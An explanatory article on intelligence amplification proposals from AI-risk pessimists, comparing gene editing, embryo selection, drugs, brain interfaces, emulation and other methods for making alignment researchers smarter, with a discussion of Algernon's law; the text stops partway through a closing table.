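# Non-genetic ways of making AI alignment researchers smarter

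## Why did some AI-risk pessimists want smarter researchers?

Intelligence amplification means raising a person's ability to solve hard problems, by any method. After 2022, a small number of people who worry about artificial intelligence began to recommend it as a safety measure. Their concern was alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI pursue what its makers or humanity want. Alignment pessimists think today's researchers will probably not solve this problem before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some of them concluded that the researchers needed to be smarter.

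The best known of these pessimists is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and turned it towards alignment a few years later. In January 2024, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It said in a footnote that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares went further and believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, but should enhance people first and leave the problem to them. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope. That December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

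### The argument

Some AI-risk pessimists argued that alignment has to work on an early try, and that current researchers seem unable to manage this but smarter people might. They also argued that people, unlike machines, start out with human values.

Engineers usually learn by making mistakes and correcting them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who now works on intelligence amplification, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) that this won't work for AGI, because a bad first attempt would kill the people who would have learned from it. Researchers would have to rely on theory and foresight instead of experiment, and he thinks those depend on brainpower more than anything else does.

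Yudkowsky and Soares made the fullest case for the next step on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the page *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue that people not only lack a solution but are also not yet at the level where believing they have one is good evidence that they do. Alchemists were in the same position when they tried to make gold. They had room for error, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect as much with a superintelligence.

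The pessimists' evidence is mostly their own reading of a young field, plus the failure of MIRI's research push, which began in 2017. A reader who replied to the MIRI announcement thought this proved little, because by their count only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, many of them with the same assumptions. The reader added that physics in the late 1800s also looked stuck until Einstein gave up the idea of absolute rest. This seems a fair reason not to read much into slow progress, though it doesn't show that the problem is within reach.

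Einstein's example also supports the other side. He worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could show its effects. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond him would notice when they were rationalizing, and would stop expecting success from plans that then fail. They are hoping for better judgement as much as better problem-solving. Nobody knows whether the two improve together at that level, because there are no such people to study.

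The last step in the argument is to explain why AI systems should not do the alignment research instead. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI able to solve the problem would be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They say humans come "pre-aligned", with the same brain architecture and basic emotions as everyone else. Critics on the forums where these ideas circulate called this a worse version of the AI companies' own plan, with people in place of AI, because developers can test and restrain software in ways that would not be allowed with a person. The main question is whether modestly altered humans would keep ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they would if the gains are slow and the people were visibly kind to begin with, but they grant that a power grab is a reasonable worry.

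These pessimists want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, so that enhanced researchers have years or decades to work. They do not expect enhanced people to win a race against AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares the idea to building cyborg horses with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T.

### Yudkowsky's list

In mid-2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, asked on Twitter what a new organisation trying to stop AI from killing everyone should research. Yudkowsky answered, "Human intelligence augmentation." He ruled out genetic modification because he thought the children would not have time to grow up, and suggested four other methods.

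He would collect the genomes of geniuses and look for variants that act on the adult brain rather than on a child's development. Such a variant might point to something one could change in a living researcher.

He would try to disable the brain's "disablers", such as the circuitry behind rationalization, which is arguing backwards from a conclusion one already wants. He had doubts about this idea, since the same circuits probably have useful functions too, and suggested that one might instead cut a trigger upstream of them. Earlier that year he had suggested a gentler version, in which people in brain scanners use live feedback to learn to notice when they are rationalizing.

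He would "upload" someone and modify the upload. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and learn as that person does.

He would also try to use brain implants like those made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink to link people in clusters of 64.

This was a tweet that gave no costs or probabilities, and Yudkowsky had already called enhancement in general a "Hail Mary pass". He skipped genetically modified children because he thought that route was too slow, and he did not say it would fail. In his survey of methods, Benson-Tilsen suggests that most of the alternatives could be quick, but he doubts that they would do enough.

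By 2025 the emphasis had moved to germline methods, which select or edit embryos, eggs or sperm so that a future child carries chosen gene variants. The website for *If Anyone Builds It* has a page to recruit biotechnologists and funders, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*. Seven of the ten items on its reading list concern germline methods, and one is Benson-Tilsen's general overview. The other two are about adults, one on gene editing and the other on brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it. Drugs, brain stimulation and emulation have no entry of their own. The change makes sense assuming the halt that the book calls for, because a long enough halt removes the objection that children take too long to grow up.

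### How much smarter?

Psychologists scale IQ so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, high scores become rare very quickly.

| SDs above the mean | IQ | Rarity, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 115 | 1 in 6 |
| +2 | 130 | 1 in 44 |
| +4 | 160 | 1 in 30,000 |
| +6 | 190 | 1 in a billion |
| +7 | 205 | 1 in a trillion |

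These figures imply that about eight living people are at +6 or above, and that it would take the population of roughly a hundred Earths to find one person at +7. No test measures anyone that far out, so the bottom rows are calculated from the normal curve.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets a goal of creating many people at +7. He argues that getting through AGI safely requires solving philosophical problems that people alive today, even the one-in-a-billion ones, cannot solve in the few decades available. He doesn't aim higher because every further change to how humans are made adds risk. The number is much more precise than the reasoning behind it, and he calls IQ a very imperfect stand-in for problem-solving ability.

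Benson-Tilsen calls producing many people at +7 "strong" amplification. His example of weak amplification is eliminating lead poisoning, which he thinks should be a priority but would not greatly raise humanity's maximum intelligence. Strong amplification is defined by the level people reach, while most claims about methods are about how much they raise intelligence. A method that works on adults can start with someone already gifted, but a researcher at +3 would still need 60 more IQ points to reach +7.

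### The genetic methods

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes methods that require people to work out for themselves what would make a brain think better from methods that let them "copy nature's work". Billions of living people already carry different genetic variants, so researchers can compare genomes with test scores to learn which variants go with higher intelligence, without knowing what any of them does in the brain. He estimates that genes account for more than 70 percent of the variation in IQ. He also counts a few non-genetic ideas as copying, including wires between brains, but a usable score already exists only for genes.

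There seem to be plenty of genetic variants to edit. In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, GeneSmith and kman (2023) estimate that between 10,000 and 24,000 variants affect intelligence, each by about 0.2 IQ points, and that the effects mostly add up. The two are pseudonymous bloggers who later founded a gene-editing company. Their main precedent is the broiler chicken, which breeders have made about 40 SDs heavier than its wild ancestor, largely by combining existing variants. They admit that the birds are unhealthy and blame the breeders' priorities. Expecting intelligence to respond as weight did means extrapolating far beyond the range of people who have ever lived.

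Embryo selection is the mildest of these methods and the only one sold commercially. A company scores the genomes of a couple's IVF embryos, and the couple implants the one with the highest score. GeneSmith and kman (2025), in *How to Make Superbabies*, put the expected gain at about 2 IQ points with two embryos, 6 with ten and 10.5 with a hundred. Each extra embryo adds less because the best of ten draws from a bell curve is about 1.5 SDs above the average, and the best of a hundred is only about 2.5 SDs above it. Critics do not dispute the size of the gain much. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also gives 6 points for ten embryos, though as an upper bound.

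Advertising can make the gain look larger. Nucleus Genomics claims to find a 14-point IQ gap between a couple's embryos (Komando, 2026, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ gap*). If that is the gap between the lowest and highest scorers, the best embryo is only about 7 points above the average of the couple's embryos. Professional bodies have called such promises premature and reckless, and *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided. By December, CBS News had covered the ethical objections on television in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). For the pessimists' purpose, the size of the effect is decisive, and 6 points is only 0.4 of an SD.

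Germline editing would change the variants directly. GeneSmith and kman calculated that 500 edits would put a child about 50 IQ points above its parents, while choosing the best of 500 embryos would add 12. They later found mistakes in their model and corrected the 50 to about 85, so these estimates are quite uncertain. Benson-Tilsen reaches 50 points another way. The existing genetic score explains a little over a ninth of the variation in IQ, so it correlates with IQ at about one third, the square root of a ninth. A genome 10 SDs above average on the score should therefore yield 10 × 1/3, or 3.3 SDs of actual IQ, which is about 50 points. Starting from average parents, that is less than halfway to his target, so he would need better scores, exceptional parents or both.

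Nobody can yet make such a child. GeneSmith and kman estimate that injecting editors into a fresh embryo allows perhaps five edits before the cells divide too far. Making hundreds would require editing stem cells, without that time limit, and then turning one into an embryo. Benson-Tilsen says the main obstacle is giving that cell the right epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes it uses. The child would then have to grow up. He accepts this delay, and in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* he rejects confident forecasts that AGI will arrive within 15 years.

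Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait, so GeneSmith and kman looked into it. GeneSmith's plan was to "make alignment researchers smarter, then kindly ask those researchers to solve alignment." Fatty particles like those in mRNA COVID vaccines would carry gene editors through the bloodstream into the brain. They assumed that about half the edits would succeed in a typical cell, and that each would have half the effect it has in an embryo, because many of the genes act while the brain is developing. After some smaller losses, about a fifth of the benefit would remain. Using the data available to them in 2023, they estimated a gain of roughly 6 points, compared with 30 for the same edits in an embryo.

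They thought the gain could pass 100 IQ points with 2,500 edits and a genetic score built from 3 million people instead of 135,000. Benson-Tilsen is much less hopeful, because adults' learning windows have closed and the edits would miss many cells. His optimistic upper limit is 2 or 3 SDs, or 30 to 45 points. Neither estimate comes from an experiment on a human brain.

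## Which methods did the surveys list, and how did they rank them?

Writers surveyed ways to make people smarter before anyone suggested using these methods on alignment researchers. Some looked for any improvement that a healthy person could use, while others asked what could take a mind far beyond the present human range. These different goals explain much of the disagreement between their rankings.

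### Surveys from before 2022

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training, surveyed the whole field in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They counted as enhancement anything that improves a mental capacity by improving how a person processes information, inside the head or outside it. The survey therefore includes school and computer software as well as drugs, magnetic stimulation, genetic modification, brain-computer interfaces and better-organised groups.

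Bostrom and Sandberg compared the size of the gains but did not rank the methods in a single order. Their rule of thumb was that biomedical methods improve performance on a typical test task by 10 to 20 percent. Memory techniques could improve performance tenfold or more, but only on the narrow task a person had practised. These figures don't convert into IQ points, so we can't use them to estimate how far a method would move someone towards +7.

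Two years later, in the summer of 2011, a small group did a survey with a purpose closer to the pessimists'. Anders (2021) describes the work in *Intelligence Amplification Map*. Geoff Anders, the founder of Leverage Research, and his colleagues were interested in a feedback loop in which intelligence amplification researchers keep making themselves smarter. They already wondered whether the people who came out of such a loop would act for humanity's benefit. Joe Corabi, the lead researcher, reviewed the literature and rated 46 methods from 1 to 5 on the size of the effect, the importance of that kind of effect, the chance of its working, and the cost.

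The nine categories were cognitive training, heuristics, creativity training, meditation, biofeedback, drugs, nutrition, exercise and physical brain stimulation. A person could try most of them without a laboratory.

The group gave good ratings only to memory techniques, such as the method of loci, in which one imagines placing the things to remember along a familiar route. It thought that every other method it could assess would either have a small effect or probably not work at all. It was undecided about dual n-back, then the most talked-about brain-training game, in which players have to notice when a square or a spoken letter matches the one from a set number of steps earlier. Early results looked promising, but critics objected to how the experimenters had timed the intelligence tests. The group tested few of the methods itself, and Anders does not put great confidence in the ratings.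 The group next looked more closely at cognitive training, although memory techniques had done best.

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked the much more demanding question of what might produce an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. He compared five paths: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

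He thought AI would probably reach superintelligence first. He considered brain emulation likely to work eventually, because it mainly needed better versions of existing technology and no great theoretical breakthrough. He still expected it to arrive after AI, partly because an incomplete understanding of the brain could help AI developers before anyone had a working upload. He considered biological enhancement clearly feasible, especially through genetic selection, but thought it would be slow and lead at best to weak forms of superintelligence. He found it implausible that a drug could make a healthy person dramatically smarter.

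Bostrom's main objection to brain-computer interfaces was that they would add little for a healthy person, not that they would come too late. A healthy person can already get information from a screen through the eyes and is held back by the time it takes to understand it, so surgery would add danger for no obvious benefit. He expected networks and organisations to help people solve problems a bit better over time.

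Superintelligence is a higher standard than the pessimists need. A method could fall short of it and still produce a researcher better than anyone alive today, so the reasons behind Bostrom's ranking are more useful than the order.

### Brain technology ranked for alignment

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to discuss what neurotechnology (tools for studying, changing or connecting to the brain) could do for alignment. The meeting followed up on discussions at a Paris event held by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* summarises their ideas, and warns that the summary may not reflect any one participant's views.

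They sorted their ideas into six clusters. One would use neurotechnology to enhance people, for example by letting AI researchers share concepts directly from brain to brain. Another was whole brain emulation, including a team of uploads that would work on alignment together. A third was "cyborgism", which interleaves human thinking with text or ideas from an AI. The other three would use brains to improve the AI instead of the researcher, by extracting human knowledge with brain-computer interfaces, studying how people form values, or turning brain signals into a reward that trains an AI.

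The participants then ranked the clusters on four criteria, with definitions that kept the different complaints apart:

| Criterion | What participants had to estimate | What they had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | How long the devices, software and methods would take | Neuroscience goes very well |
| Feasibility | The chance that the approach could work | Good enough neurotechnology and AI methods exist |
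| Impact | How much it would help alignment | The approach succeeds, and deadlines do not matter |
| Cost | Which clusters are cheap and which expensive | Nothing further |

Participants thought the clusters that would help alignment most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop, although these definitions allow a cluster to be slow but very likely to work. Cyborgism was an exception, because participants ranked it as slow and hard but did not expect it to help much even if it worked.

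This pattern is limited evidence, partly because there were only six clusters to compare. Participants chose which breakout room to join, and each room ranked one criterion, so the correlation is between the opinions of separate small groups. An even split among three rooms would have put about five people in each. Nobody joined the room for cost, so the organisers quickly filled in that ranking themselves. In their ranking, the less feasible clusters cost more, but they told readers to be cautious about this result.

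The discussion partly explains why the useful options looked slow. Mapping a brain from its smallest parts upwards may not scale to a whole human brain before AGI arrives. Functional MRI can already scan a living brain from outside by tracking changes in blood flow, but its resolution of about a millimetre and a second is far too coarse to follow single neurons. Electrodes can follow single neurons, but they damage too many cells to cover a whole brain. All of this depends on medical regulators and on new hardware, which takes longer to develop than software.

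Participants agreed that emulation was among the most uncertain approaches. They preferred to spread money over several clusters, because a single expensive approach might fail after the others had fallen behind. They also worried that some of the work might speed up AI more than alignment, in which case it should perhaps not count as an alignment approach.

### Copying nature or working it out

Benson-Tilsen's October 2024 survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, has become the pessimists' main reference. It is the only literature review on the *If Anyone Builds It* reading list, where Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not experts in the relevant biotechnology. The pessimists therefore rely a good deal on one person's judgement.

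He starts with a table comparing the methods, but stresses that he made up the numbers, so his written reasons are a better guide to his ranking. They depend on his distinction between copying nature and working things out for ourselves. One can copy nature by comparing genomes, or by identifying what increased as humans evolved to be clever and adding more of it.

Whole brain emulation is one of the methods that require figuring out which changes make a brain think better. Even a perfect copy of a researcher would be no smarter than the original, though a computer might run it faster. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that anyone is close to a perfect copy. Scientists know something about what happens in a neuron within a second, but little about processes that take longer than about five seconds, and he thinks these slower processes are essential to the kind of thinking he cares about. Testing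 a complete emulation would be very expensive, and it is hard to know what result a test of only one part should give.

His other objections to emulation are about its dangers. A partial success could be a major step towards AGI, and the skull would not limit an emulation's size as it limits an edited person's brain. He also expects a high risk of value drift (an unwanted change in what a person or an emulation cares about). The parts of the brain that matter most for values vary more in their physiology, so they would take more work to model, and developers might fill the gaps with anything that seemed to work. All the other methods start with a normal, working human brain.

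Brain-to-brain connections count as a form of copying. Benson-Tilsen does not see how a computer in someone's head would make them better at philosophy, because nobody knows what the program should do. Neurons, however, can already make use of other neurons, so one could add artificial wiring between distant parts of one brain, connect two people, or connect a person to brain tissue in a vat.

All three are limited by their electrodes, which currently kill more neurons than they record and would not carry the two-way chemical signals that real synapses use. Existing implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections. He guesses that extra wiring within one brain would need more than a million to make a major difference, and that linking two people might need about a hundred times fewer. He thinks linking people is worth trying because it will probably be feasible soon, but he is not sure that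 the pair would be much better at philosophy. For wiring within one brain, his main doubts are about the size of the gain and whether anyone can build it.

Another method, which would not need electrodes, is to grow more than 100 million neurons, or stem cells that can become neurons, and transplant them into a person's brain. The survey lists several problems, including the surgery, the poor quality of neurons grown in a laboratory, and the difficulty of getting them to connect properly. Adding neurons also might not help if thinking is limited by communication between distant brain regions rather than by the number of neurons.

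Benson-Tilsen is less sure about signalling molecules. A few of them might switch on large programmes of brain activity, much as hormones do, and perhaps give adults back some of a child's ability to learn. But the brain prunes connections as it grows up, and a drug may not be able to bring them back. He says he has not looked into this enough to know whether it makes sense.

His last category is support for thinking, which includes text editors, search engines, habits such as mathematical proof, and the culture of a good research group. These have obviously helped people. He objects that nobody can see another person's thinking directly, so a method that works for one person is hard to copy or repair in another. The method may have depended on circumstances its inventor never noticed.

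He covers the remaining methods briefly at the end. He calls brain training, drugs for healthy people, memory techniques, good sleep and note-taking software "weaksauce", meaning too weak to make a genius. He thinks magnetic stimulation and ultrasound probably belong with them, because they might remove something that holds a person back but would not raise that person's best thinking. He gives slightly better odds to neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a live measurement of it, and rejects large language models in one word.

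A later article, *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, explains why one might skip small improvements. The hard part is finding a good reason to believe that a method raises general intelligence at all, and once researchers have that reason, they can probably make the method strong. This is plausible for gene editing, where one can make more edits, but seems less convincing for a drug that stops helping above a certain dose.

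Readers disagreed with parts of the overview. One, who had spent years on this kind of research before moving to alignment, thought that brain-computer interfaces had more potential than Benson-Tilsen allowed, and that tissue implants would be even harder than he imagined, since badly connected neurons can do more harm than missing ones. Another thought emulation was closer than he indicated in his table, and others defended meditation. None of these readers had more data than he did on how much smarter a person would become.

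In August 2025, a contributor to the forum LessWrong surveyed biological methods for adults other than gene editing. The aim, more modest than Benson-Tilsen's, was to produce people at least as able as existing geniuses. The contributor looked for a few molecules that control many of the genes connected with intelligence, and for ways to help neurons grow branches, insulate their connections or manage their energy supply. The contributor advised against just enlarging the brain, because the link between brain size and IQ shrinks or disappears when researchers compare siblings. The survey does not rank the methods by expected gain, and the contributor admits that nobody has a robust estimate of how much any of them would raise IQ.

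### A grant round in 2026

In 2026 some of these judgements began to affect funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund opened a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment" with an estimated $2–4 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, about a tenth of what the fund expected to distribute that year. The round invited technical work on enhancement and philosophical work on how people should use it. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

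The fund's reason for the round differs from the pessimists'. It hopes enhancement, especially of intelligence, will help people keep pace with AI economically and ecologically. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect enhancement to do this.

The fund chose Benson-Tilsen as one of its application evaluators. In April he published a wish list under his forum name, TsviBT (2026), in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*. He could not approve grants alone, and he said the opinions were his and not the fund's. The list is still useful as an update to his 2024 ranking, because he had to say what would persuade him to recommend a project.

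Genetic work on future children still ranked first and got its own section. He now said explicitly that emulation's danger put him off more than its difficulty, and that he wouldn't want to help unless someone changed his mind about its safety. He still found brain interfaces interesting but did not know how to speed them up. He asked for analyses of how they could make anyone much smarter and how to reduce the damage electrodes do.

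He was also interested in making adult brain cells more like young ones, if the aim was a large gain. He thought existing projects were too modest, but he remained sceptical because an ambitious one could damage what a person has already learned or cause mental illness.

The list is slightly more favorable to weak methods than the overview was. TsviBT said he could support a method with a good chance of a modest gain, perhaps even brain stimulation, if the gain was "genuine", meaning that the person gets better at solving hard problems. Staying awake longer, feeling happier or doing better on a test that does not carry over to anything else would not count. Software tools would have to meet a heavy burden of proof.

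A reader asked whether biological enhancement could arrive in time to matter. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would like something faster than genetic methods, but did not see anything that seemed likely to work. He ranks the non-genetic methods lower because he doubts their gains or, with emulation, fears the consequences.

### Where the verdicts agree

The authors agree most about drugs, which have at least been tested in trials on healthy people. They also agree that genetic selection can work but is slow. Bostrom counted the delay against it when comparing it with AI, while Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time.

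Memory techniques ranked highest of the 46 methods in the 2011 map, but Benson-Tilsen briefly dismisses them. Both judgements can be right because the value of a method depends on the goal. A person may learn to memorise a long list of numbers without getting any better at finding a new theory.

Emulation drew the widest range of objections. Bostrom expected AI to arrive first, the workshop participants were unsure emulation would work, and Benson-Tilsen worries most about what would happen if it partly worked. Evidence that emulation could arrive sooner would answer Bostrom's objection but make Benson-Tilsen's more urgent.

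In the table below, a dash means that the survey gave the method no separate verdict.

| Method | Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) or Bostrom (2014) | Anders (2011 survey) | Workshop (2023) | Benson-Tilsen (2024, 2026) | What the verdicts rest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory techniques | Very large gains on narrow tasks | Most promising | – | Too weak | Experiments on memory; judgement about wider use |
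| Drugs | Modest gains | Not promising | – | Too weak | Trials of existing drugs |
| Outside brain stimulation | Modest gains | Not promising | – | Probably too weak | Some trials; judgement about the upper limit |
| Implants and linked brains | Unlikely to give superintelligence | – | Part of the enhancement cluster | Linking people worth trying; large gains uncertain | Judgement about the gain; measurements of the hardware |
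| Added brain tissue | – | – | – | Risky and hard to connect | Judgement, with small experiments on repair |
| Signalling molecules | – | – | – | Too little known | Judgement |
| Whole brain emulation | Likely to work, but after AI | – | Among the most uncertain | Difficult and too dangerous | Judgement |
| Tools and organisations | Gradual help | – | – | Hard to copy and spread | History for past gains; judgement for large new ones |
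| Genetic selection or editing of future children | Feasible but slow | – | – | Most likely to work | Genetic data; no enhanced adults to test |

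## Why did pessimists expect easy enhancements to achieve little?

Benson-Tilsen dismissed drugs, brain training and most brain stimulation in a line or two each, without going through the trials. His confidence rested on two general arguments. The first is that evolution has already used up the easy improvements. The second, which he set out in 2026, is that small improvements are a poor goal even if some remain. These arguments concern how much a method could achieve and don't imply that weak methods would arrive too late. Some are already on sale.

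### Algernon's law

The evolutionary argument got its name from *Algernon's Law*, a web page that Yudkowsky (1996) wrote as a teenager. He stated the law as "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines.

Suppose that slightly more of some brain chemical made people much cleverer with no drawback. Mutations that change the amount of a brain chemical are not rare, so if cleverer people also left more descendants, the right mutation would have spread to everybody. Not everybody is that clever, so either the extra chemical doesn't work or it has a drawback. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* includes a more careful version of this argument, which is that if intelligence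 is an advantage when all else is equal, any change that raises it must bring some disadvantage or must have been out of evolution's reach.

The law covers only changes that are both simple and large, and "disadvantage" means fewer surviving descendants, which need not be bad for the person. Yudkowsky meant it as a guide for people who wanted to enhance brains, and he wrote that they could get around it, but not "by accident". His own plan was to stimulate particular emotional circuits in children, so that one mental ability would grow at the expense of others.

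In a January 2009 essay, he added that the parts of a brain are adapted to one another. Each works properly only while its neighbours behave as usual, so enlarging one may upset the rest. He cited the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who traces some symptoms of Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, to a frontal cortex that is too large relative to the rest of the brain. Children with the syndrome can be very sociable and lack the ordinary fear of strangers. One reader objected that living systems are generally robust to disturbance, which is a fair reason not to expect disaster from every change. But the same reader noted that a robust system also resists deliberate changes.

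In his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky also asked people who take drugs to boost acetylcholine, a chemical messenger involved in memory, why the brain doesn't already make more of it if more has no downside.

Slate Star Codex's *Cognitive Enhancers* (2018) describes research that suggests why easy enhancements might achieve little. People took galantamine, a drug that raises acetylcholine, and the researchers concluded that acetylcholine controls how fast memory updates. The effect was larger in lighter people, who got more of the drug for their weight. Computer scientists call this speed the learning rate, and a higher rate isn't always better. Suppose a program learning to tell cats from dogs calls its first Chihuahua a cat. With a very low learning rate it will hardly learn from the correction, and with a very high one it may start calling small cats dogs. The best rate depends on how much one surprising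 case should count, so a drug that raises the learning rate will help with some tasks and hurt with others.

*Why Aren't We Smarter Already*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, makes a broader version of this argument. It points to unintended side effects of enhancement and to the inverted U, a common pattern in which performance rises with the dose of a drug and then falls. Someone already near the top of the curve has little to gain from a higher dose.

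*The Algernon Argument* (Gwern, 2010) applied the law to supplements. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who tests many supplements on himself, distrusts any claim that combines a large benefit, no side effects and a simple change. But he accepts a supplement when he can say why evolution would not have supplied its effect. He took vitamin D because he gets much less sun than his ancestors did, and melatonin because electric light disturbs sleep. He also sometimes took modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. He justified this partly on the grounds that it seems to make the body burn more calories, which would have been a serious disadvantage when food was scarce.

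Gwern's critics replied that evolution often gets stuck. If two mutations help together but each does harm alone, natural selection is unlikely to produce the pair. Gwern answered that he had never claimed the brain was the best possible. Getting stuck explains why a complicated package of changes might work, but gives no reason to expect much from a single simple change. Others said that his argument would also wrongly predict that penicillin is useless, since the human body never evolved to make it. *Subject X17′s Surgery* also disputed Yudkowsky's early claim that no simple operation could greatly raise intelligence, and noted that he seemed to have partly taken it back.

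### Ways around the law

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) worked out when such objections succeed. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, they ask why people have not already evolved to have a proposed enhancement, and they accept three kinds of answer.

One is that a trade-off has changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. Among hunter-gatherers who were often short of food, a brain that used more energy could have done more harm than good, but today it would only require a few extra meals. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have loosened that limit. A treatment that slightly increased brain growth in the womb would therefore pass the test.

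Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about modafinil than Gwern is. Sleep does more than save energy, and nobody fully understands what else it does, so a drug that reduces sleep may do hidden harm. They and Gwern applied the same principle but reached different conclusions because Gwern was thinking about calories, while they were thinking about sleep's other functions. Applying the principle well therefore depends on guessing correctly why the brain is the way it is.

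People may also value something that natural selection does not favour. The plainest example in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, is contraceptives. Humans unsurprisingly never evolved a way to turn off their fertility at will, but many people are glad to have one. In an example closer to research, Yudkowsky wished in 1996 that he could work on one task for life without boredom or burnout, which he thought evolution had no reason to allow.

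This answer works only if one can identify an enhancement's drawback and is willing to accept it. For example, researchers engineered "Doogie" mice to have better memories, but the mice also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. If nobody can identify a memory pill's drawback, Bostrom and colleagues advise caution, because the drawback may be a medical problem that appears years later.

Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement. No animal could have grown a silicon chip to help its neurons. The appendix may be a subtler case. People might be better off without one, and a surgeon can remove it all at once, but natural selection could not shrink it away step by step because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.

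Bostrom and colleagues answer the point about penicillin by adding a condition. Evolution must have been unable to get the same effect by any other means, as well as unable to produce the particular device or chemical. Human bodies don't make caffeine, for instance, but caffeine works by blocking the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that makes people sleepy. Mutations could have weakened those receptors instead.

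These exceptions account for part of the pessimists' ranking. A drug that turns an existing system up or down does badly on the test, since a mutation could have done much the same. Implants do better because they add wires and outside power. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* gives a different reason why genetic selection passes the test. Natural selection can remove only so many of the slightly harmful mutations that people carry, and a laboratory could select much more strongly. There can still be other reasons to doubt a method that passes.

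The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the test assumes evolution is better at optimising than it is. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution only causes too many false alarms, so an enhancement that passes anyway deserves more trust. But the pessimists mostly use Algernon's law to reject methods, so false alarms could lead them to reject ones that work. Failing the test is a reason to want good trials of a method, but it can't replace them.

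Methods for enhancing adults face another limit, which also applies to gene editing in adults. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, points out that much of the variation in human ability arises during early brain development. The wide gap between an average person and a genius shows how capable human brains can be, but it is weak evidence that an average adult's brain can be changed into a genius's.

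### Why not start small?

Algernon's law may leave room for small gains, which raises the question of why the pessimists don't pursue those first. In a 2026 answer, Benson-Tilsen classifies methods by the size of the gain. Weak methods add less than 1 SD, medium ones add 1 to 2.5 SD, and strong ones add more than 2.5 SD.

He thinks the returns to intelligence rise, so that going from IQ 130 to 160 increases a person's expected benefit to the world by much more than going from 100 to 130. He marks this claim "citation needed" and gives no data for it. If he is right, a small chance of a strong method can be worth more than a good chance of a weak one. His claim is plausible for problems that only a few people can solve, which is how the pessimists see alignment, but less plausible for work that many competent people can share.

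He also doubts that most weak methods raise general intelligence, the shared ability that helps explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They are more likely to improve alertness, focus or mood. These are useful, but he doesn't expect them to raise the limit on how complex an idea someone can understand or invent. He also doesn't expect them to triple how fast a person learns, although he says some people already learn three times as fast as others.

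Benson-Tilsen thinks that adding up small gains from methods of the same kind soon runs into a ceiling, as with stimulants, where a higher dose eventually starts to hurt. Many other methods only repair a deficit, so they offer no further gain once it is fixed. For example, removing lead from drinking water protects children's brains, but it can't be repeated once the lead is gone.

It is also hard to get people to use a weak method. Sleep is free and helps people think, yet a quarter or more of American adults sleep badly. He compares this with a hypothetical brain stimulator worn for 40 minutes a day, which many people would find about as inconvenient as going to bed on time.

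### The arithmetic of rare ability

A small shift in the average can greatly increase the number of people at the extreme. Benson-Tilsen supposes that 10 percent of a population uses a method that adds 0.5 SD, or 7.5 IQ points, and asks how many more people end up above IQ 160.

On a bell curve, about 1 person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160, which is 4 SDs above the mean. A user who gains 7.5 points only needs to start above 152.5, or 3.5 SDs above the mean, as about 1 in 4,300 people do. People above 160 therefore become about 7.3 times as common among users (31,600 / 4,300). The other 90 percent of the population has not changed, so the total number of people above 160 is (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 7.3), or about 1.6, times what it was.

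He compares this with a strong method that adds 3 SDs and has a tenth as many users. They need to start only above 115, and about 1 person in 6 does. For a population of 10 million, the results are:

| Method | Users | People above IQ 160 | Compared with no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | about 320 | – |
| Weak, +0.5 SD | 1,000,000 | about 520 | 1.6 times |
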